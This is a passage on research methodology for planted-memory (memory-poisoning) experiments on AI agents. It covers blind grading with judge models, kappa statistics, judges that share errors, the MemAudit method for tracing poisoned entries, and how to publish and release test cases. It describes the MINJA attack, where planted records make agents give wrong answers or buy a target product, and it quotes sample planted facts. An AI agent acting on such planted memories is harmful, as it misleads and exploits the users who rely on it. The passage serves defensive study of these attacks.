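Pan and colleagues used blind grading for the free-form answers in *MemForm*. A program first looked for a plain statement of one of the two possible actions, which settled 22.5% of the judgments. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, settled another 58.6%, and a stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, settled the remaining 18.9%. The two models saw the task, the response and two candidate behaviours, labelled A and B, and decided whether the response endorsed A, B, both or neither. They did not see the memory and were not told which behaviour was correct or which one the altered memory favoured. Pan and colleagues did not repeat the grading without blinding, so the effect of blinding on the scores is unknown.

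Researchers should also shuffle which behaviour is labelled A, because some judge models favour an answer for its position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, asked 21 judge models to choose the better of two answers, showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer about half the time. The actual share differed from half by 12.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Both judges gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so consistent verdicts don't rule out position bias.

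A rubric written before anyone reads the outputs fixes how difficult cases will be scored. For the Sydney question, it might count "I believe it's Sydney" as the planted answer, "Your notes say Sydney, but it's Canberra" as the right answer, and "Your notes say Sydney" as a separate category. If many altered responses take the last form, the rule for scoring them could decide the result, and a researcher who writes that rule after seeing the responses can bias the result, perhaps without meaning to.

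### Cohen's kappa

Two graders can agree often simply because one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows two invented sets of 100 responses. In each, the 10 disagreements are split evenly, so the two graders use the label "planted" the same number of times.

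| | Planted answers rare | Planted answers common |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders say "planted" | 5 | 45 |
| Both say "not planted" | 85 | 45 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement, pₒ | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement, pₑ | 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% |
| κ | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

In the first set, 15 responses get a "planted" label from at least one grader, but the graders agree on only five of them. Clean runs usually resemble this set, so a study should report kappa separately for clean and altered runs.

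Norman and colleagues' main result shows why the details of the calculation matter. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, every judge's raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but this probably explains only part of it, because their raw figure leaves out pairs that people rated as ties and kappa appears to include them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa, had raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. If both figures covered the same pairs, chance agreement would have to be 69%, but two equally common labels give only 50%.

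Their comparison between benchmarks is more useful for choosing a judge. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise objectively correct answers. A good kappa on a different task is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise adoption. What counts as a good kappa also depends on how well people agree with one another. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the average kappa between human annotators was 0.801, so we shouldn't expect a judge model to agree with any one of them much better than that.

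### When judges agree and are wrong

Suppose that in 100 altered runs, a model adopts the Sydney entry 30 times, answers Canberra 50 times, and says only "Your notes say Sydney" 20 times. Two judge models count the last 20 as adoption. They agree on every response, so kappa is 1, but they put the adoption rate at 50% instead of 30%.

Judge models tend to share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch collected 5,003 items with human ratings and gave them to three ordinary judge models and to Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for fixed answers without writing text. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the judge models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, whereas independent errors would have coincided 50.3% of the time. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors, so adding a third judge or a stronger one may not help.

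An "error" here means a judge model's verdict that differs from the human rating, and the human raters often disagreed with each other. The judge models may also share a stricter standard than the raters did, which would make some of these verdicts defensible. But a study of what people would count as adoption still needs human ratings.

For *MemForm*, Pan and colleagues had two other models recheck 336 judgments by the main grader. The two models agreed with the main grader on 94.9% and 92.9% of them (κ = 0.891 and 0.850) and with each other on 96.4% (κ = 0.927). Pan and colleagues present this as evidence of consistency, not accuracy, because the models may make the same mistakes. The same caution applies to the agreement between Wang and colleagues' two judges of resistance, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (κ = 0.917).

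A sample of responses labelled by people can reveal errors that the judges share. One such sample showed that the program used by Gao and colleagues was counting some ambiguous responses as planted answers. The sample should cover every condition and every label, and the people labelling it should not know the condition either. It also has to include responses on which the judges agreed, because checking only their disagreements would miss any mistake they both made.

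### Finding planted entries afterwards

An auditor can trace planted entries easily if the experimenter kept a record of them. Karunanidhi saved the identifier of each of the 360 false entries when writing it to memory, which made it possible to delete them all and restore the clean store exactly. In longer experiments, the record also needs to include any copies the agent writes later.

A company whose assistant has started to misbehave has no such record. *MemAudit*, published in May 2026, is a method for finding the responsible entries by working backwards from bad outputs. It gives each entry two scores. The first comes from removing a retrieved entry, running the request again, and measuring how much the harm falls. The second looks for entries that contradict others on the same subject:

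A(m) = Σ w(m, n) × sim(m, n).

The sum covers the neighbours n of entry m in the store. The similarity of their meanings is sim, and w measures how strongly they contradict each other, according to a small language model. After putting the two scores on a common scale, the method combines them as

suspicion = 0.6 × removal score + 0.4 × contradiction score.

It adds up the removal scores over all the bad outputs, ranks the entries, and then deletes the most suspicious ones together, so that an early deletion can't change the scores of later entries.

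*MemAudit* tests its audit on MINJA, which plants false records through ordinary questions. In one test, the planted records made an agent give the wrong letter on multiple-choice questions that mentioned food. In the other, they made a shopping agent buy a particular product when a customer wanted a toothbrush. The table shows how often the attack succeeded before and after the audit.

| Test | Model | Before | Removal score only | Contradiction score only | Both scores |
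|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Questions | GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Questions | DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping | DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

Deleting the same number of entries at random still let the attack succeed 49% to 87% of the time, so the ranking clearly works better than chance. But the near-perfect results depend on the weight given to the removal score. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, the attack succeeded 19% to 40% of the time. The developers also re-tested the agent on the same tasks they used for the audit. If they chose 0.6 after seeing the results on those tasks, the method would probably do worse on new ones.

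The method also fails when planted entries make up too much of the store. It worked at 20% in the question test and 15% in the shopping test. At about 25%, the attack still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time on questions and 80% to 87% on shopping after the audit, close to the rates before it. Removing entries one at a time works badly when so many are redundant, and the planted entries look less unusual because they agree with one another.

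Other details make the results harder to trust. For DeepSeek on questions, with 20% of the store planted, the success rate after the audit is 10% in the main results but 0% in the analysis of different proportions. That analysis also lists the same "before" rate for every proportion, even for a store with no planted entries. The results are averages over 10 runs without error bars, and there is no public code or data to help resolve the discrepancy.

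An auditor using *MemAudit* doesn't need to know which entries are false, but someone must already have noticed the harm. The auditor must be able to rerun the agent, and must either have a log of the retrieved entries or be able to reproduce the retrieval. The auditor also needs a rule for recognising harm. *MemAudit* describes an auditor who doesn't know the attacker's goal, yet its own rule checks for the shifted answer letters or a purchase of the target product. In practice, a user's complaint might be enough to define the rule. If a user reports that the assistant keeps saying Sydney, the auditor can count that answer as harm without knowing who planted the entry or why.

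Planted-memory experiments are a good way to test memory audits because the experimenter has a full list of the planted entries. The auditor could delete suspect entries without seeing the list, then compare the deletions with it. This would show what share of the planted entries the audit found and how many harmless ones it deleted, neither of which can be inferred from a lower attack success rate.

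### What to publish with a result

Readers also need enough information to judge construct validity, which is whether a score supports the claim made from it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure and 53.4% gave evidence that they had measured it, but only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In a planted-memory study, "adoption" is the term that most needs a definition.

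| What to publish | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model, memory system and judge, with dates | A product can change while its name stays the same |
| The stored text as well as the supplied text | The system may have rewritten the claim |
| The number of attempts, and how many passed each stage | Rates with different denominators are easy to confuse |
| Excluded questions and failed runs, with reasons | Exclusions can change a rate or a ranking |
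| The result of every comparison run | The planted answer may be common without planting |
| Repeated runs | Some answers change by chance |
| Intervals that treat paraphrases of one fact as related | Five wordings of a fact are not five independent tests |
| The rate of voiced suspicion in each condition | The model may be reacting to the test |
| Results that showed no effect | Publishing only successes exaggerates how well attacks or defences work |

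Karunanidhi gives dated versions of the judge model and the model that wrote the false entries, and the exact revisions of the datasets and memory software. Rao and Callison-Burch used model names without version dates, but they list the days they ran each test. This is less precise, but it would help a reader work out whether a company had updated a model between tests.

*MemForm* gives an unusually complete account of its exclusions. Quality checks removed 22 cases from the multiple-choice tests and 119 from the free-form ones. Papers should also count failed judgments. Rao and Callison-Burch left out items for which a judge returned no usable verdict, and warn that their tables therefore cover slightly different sets of items.

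A repeated test has to run the model again. Many researchers save responses and reuse them when a request is repeated, which saves money but makes the second result identical to the first. In one *MemForm* experiment, the memory formed in a new way matched the original memory in all 353 cases. Pan and colleagues explain that identical requests may have reused saved responses, so the match is not an independent replication. Norman and colleagues turned off saved responses when they tested whether judges were consistent.

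Intervals are often too narrow because researchers treat related questions as independent. Suppose a study tests 100 false facts, each in five wordings, and the model adopts the false statement in half of the 500 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of 50% ± 4.4 percentage points. But if the model always treats all five wordings of a fact alike, there are really only 100 independent results, and the interval is ± 9.8 points. For cases in between, the variance grows by a factor of approximately

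1 + (k − 1) × r,

where k is the number of wordings per fact and r is the correlation between results for the same fact. If r is 0.5, the factor is 3, the 500 runs are worth about 167 independent ones, and the interval is ± 7.6 points.

Resampling whole facts is a practical way to handle this. The researcher draws 100 facts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all five results for each, and calculates the adoption rate. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the rate varies. Pan and colleagues resampled whole cases 10,000 times, keeping together the questions in cases that had several. But one scenario can supply a case for several of *MemForm*'s five kinds of change, so resampling whole scenarios would be safer for averages across those kinds.

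Null results also need intervals. The default defence that Karunanidhi tested had no significant effect, but the approximate 95% interval for the change in accuracy is −5 to +8 percentage points, so a modest benefit is still possible. Karunanidhi also discloses that a preregistered test, in which an attacker would adapt to the screening, was not finished, and does not claim that the screening would withstand such an attacker. Without this disclosure, readers might assume that nobody had thought of the test.

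### Releasing the cases

Publishing the planted statements lets other researchers repeat a study, but it also exposes the statements to model developers and attackers.

| Arrangement | Who can repeat the study | Risk of entering training data | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone | High | Little for plain false statements, more for tuned text |
| Some cases held back | Anyone, with the public cases | Lower for the cases held back | Depends on what is public |
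| Access on request | People the researchers approve | Lower if recipients keep the cases private | Lower |

Karunanidhi released the false entries, the testing software and summary results. Nobody had tuned the entries, so they are of very little use to an attacker. Readers can't tell from the summary results how many of the wrong answers matched the planted ones. Publishing each response would let them count the matches without another run and regrade the responses with a different rubric.

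Pan and colleagues released *MemForm*'s cases and evaluation code but are withholding the code that constructs the cases until a journal or conference accepts the paper. Until then, others can repeat the tests but can't make new cases in exactly the same way. This matters because making new cases is one of the main ways to avoid testing models on cases they have already seen.

Training on published cases could affect planted-memory tests in two ways. A model might learn to recognise "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as a standard test item and reject it for that reason, which would make it look more resistant than it is. It might also learn invented facts, such as that Tarnisk is the capital of Velturra. It may then give that answer even without a planted memory, so the test would no longer have a clean baseline.

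Bean and colleagues recommend checking for this kind of contamination and keeping some items private. They also suggest adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to keep a benchmark out of their training data. This works only if developers search for the string and copies of the benchmark retain it. A private set can reveal contamination that the string didn't prevent, because a model that does much better on the public cases than on similar private ones has probably seen the public ones. All versions of a fact should go in the same set, since a model that has seen the public version could recognize a private paraphrase. Testing a commercial model also means sending the private cases to the company that runs it, so researchers need to know whether the company keeps such requests or trains on them.

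Access on request makes most sense for text tuned to get past a defence and for transcripts that contain personal information. Its main weakness is that the researchers decide who may check their work, and they may stop answering requests after a few years. An independent institute could instead hold the material and run it for others. Most of a typical study doesn't need this protection, so researchers can usually publish the rubric, the scores, the counts at each stage and the results of the comparison runs even when the tuned text stays private.
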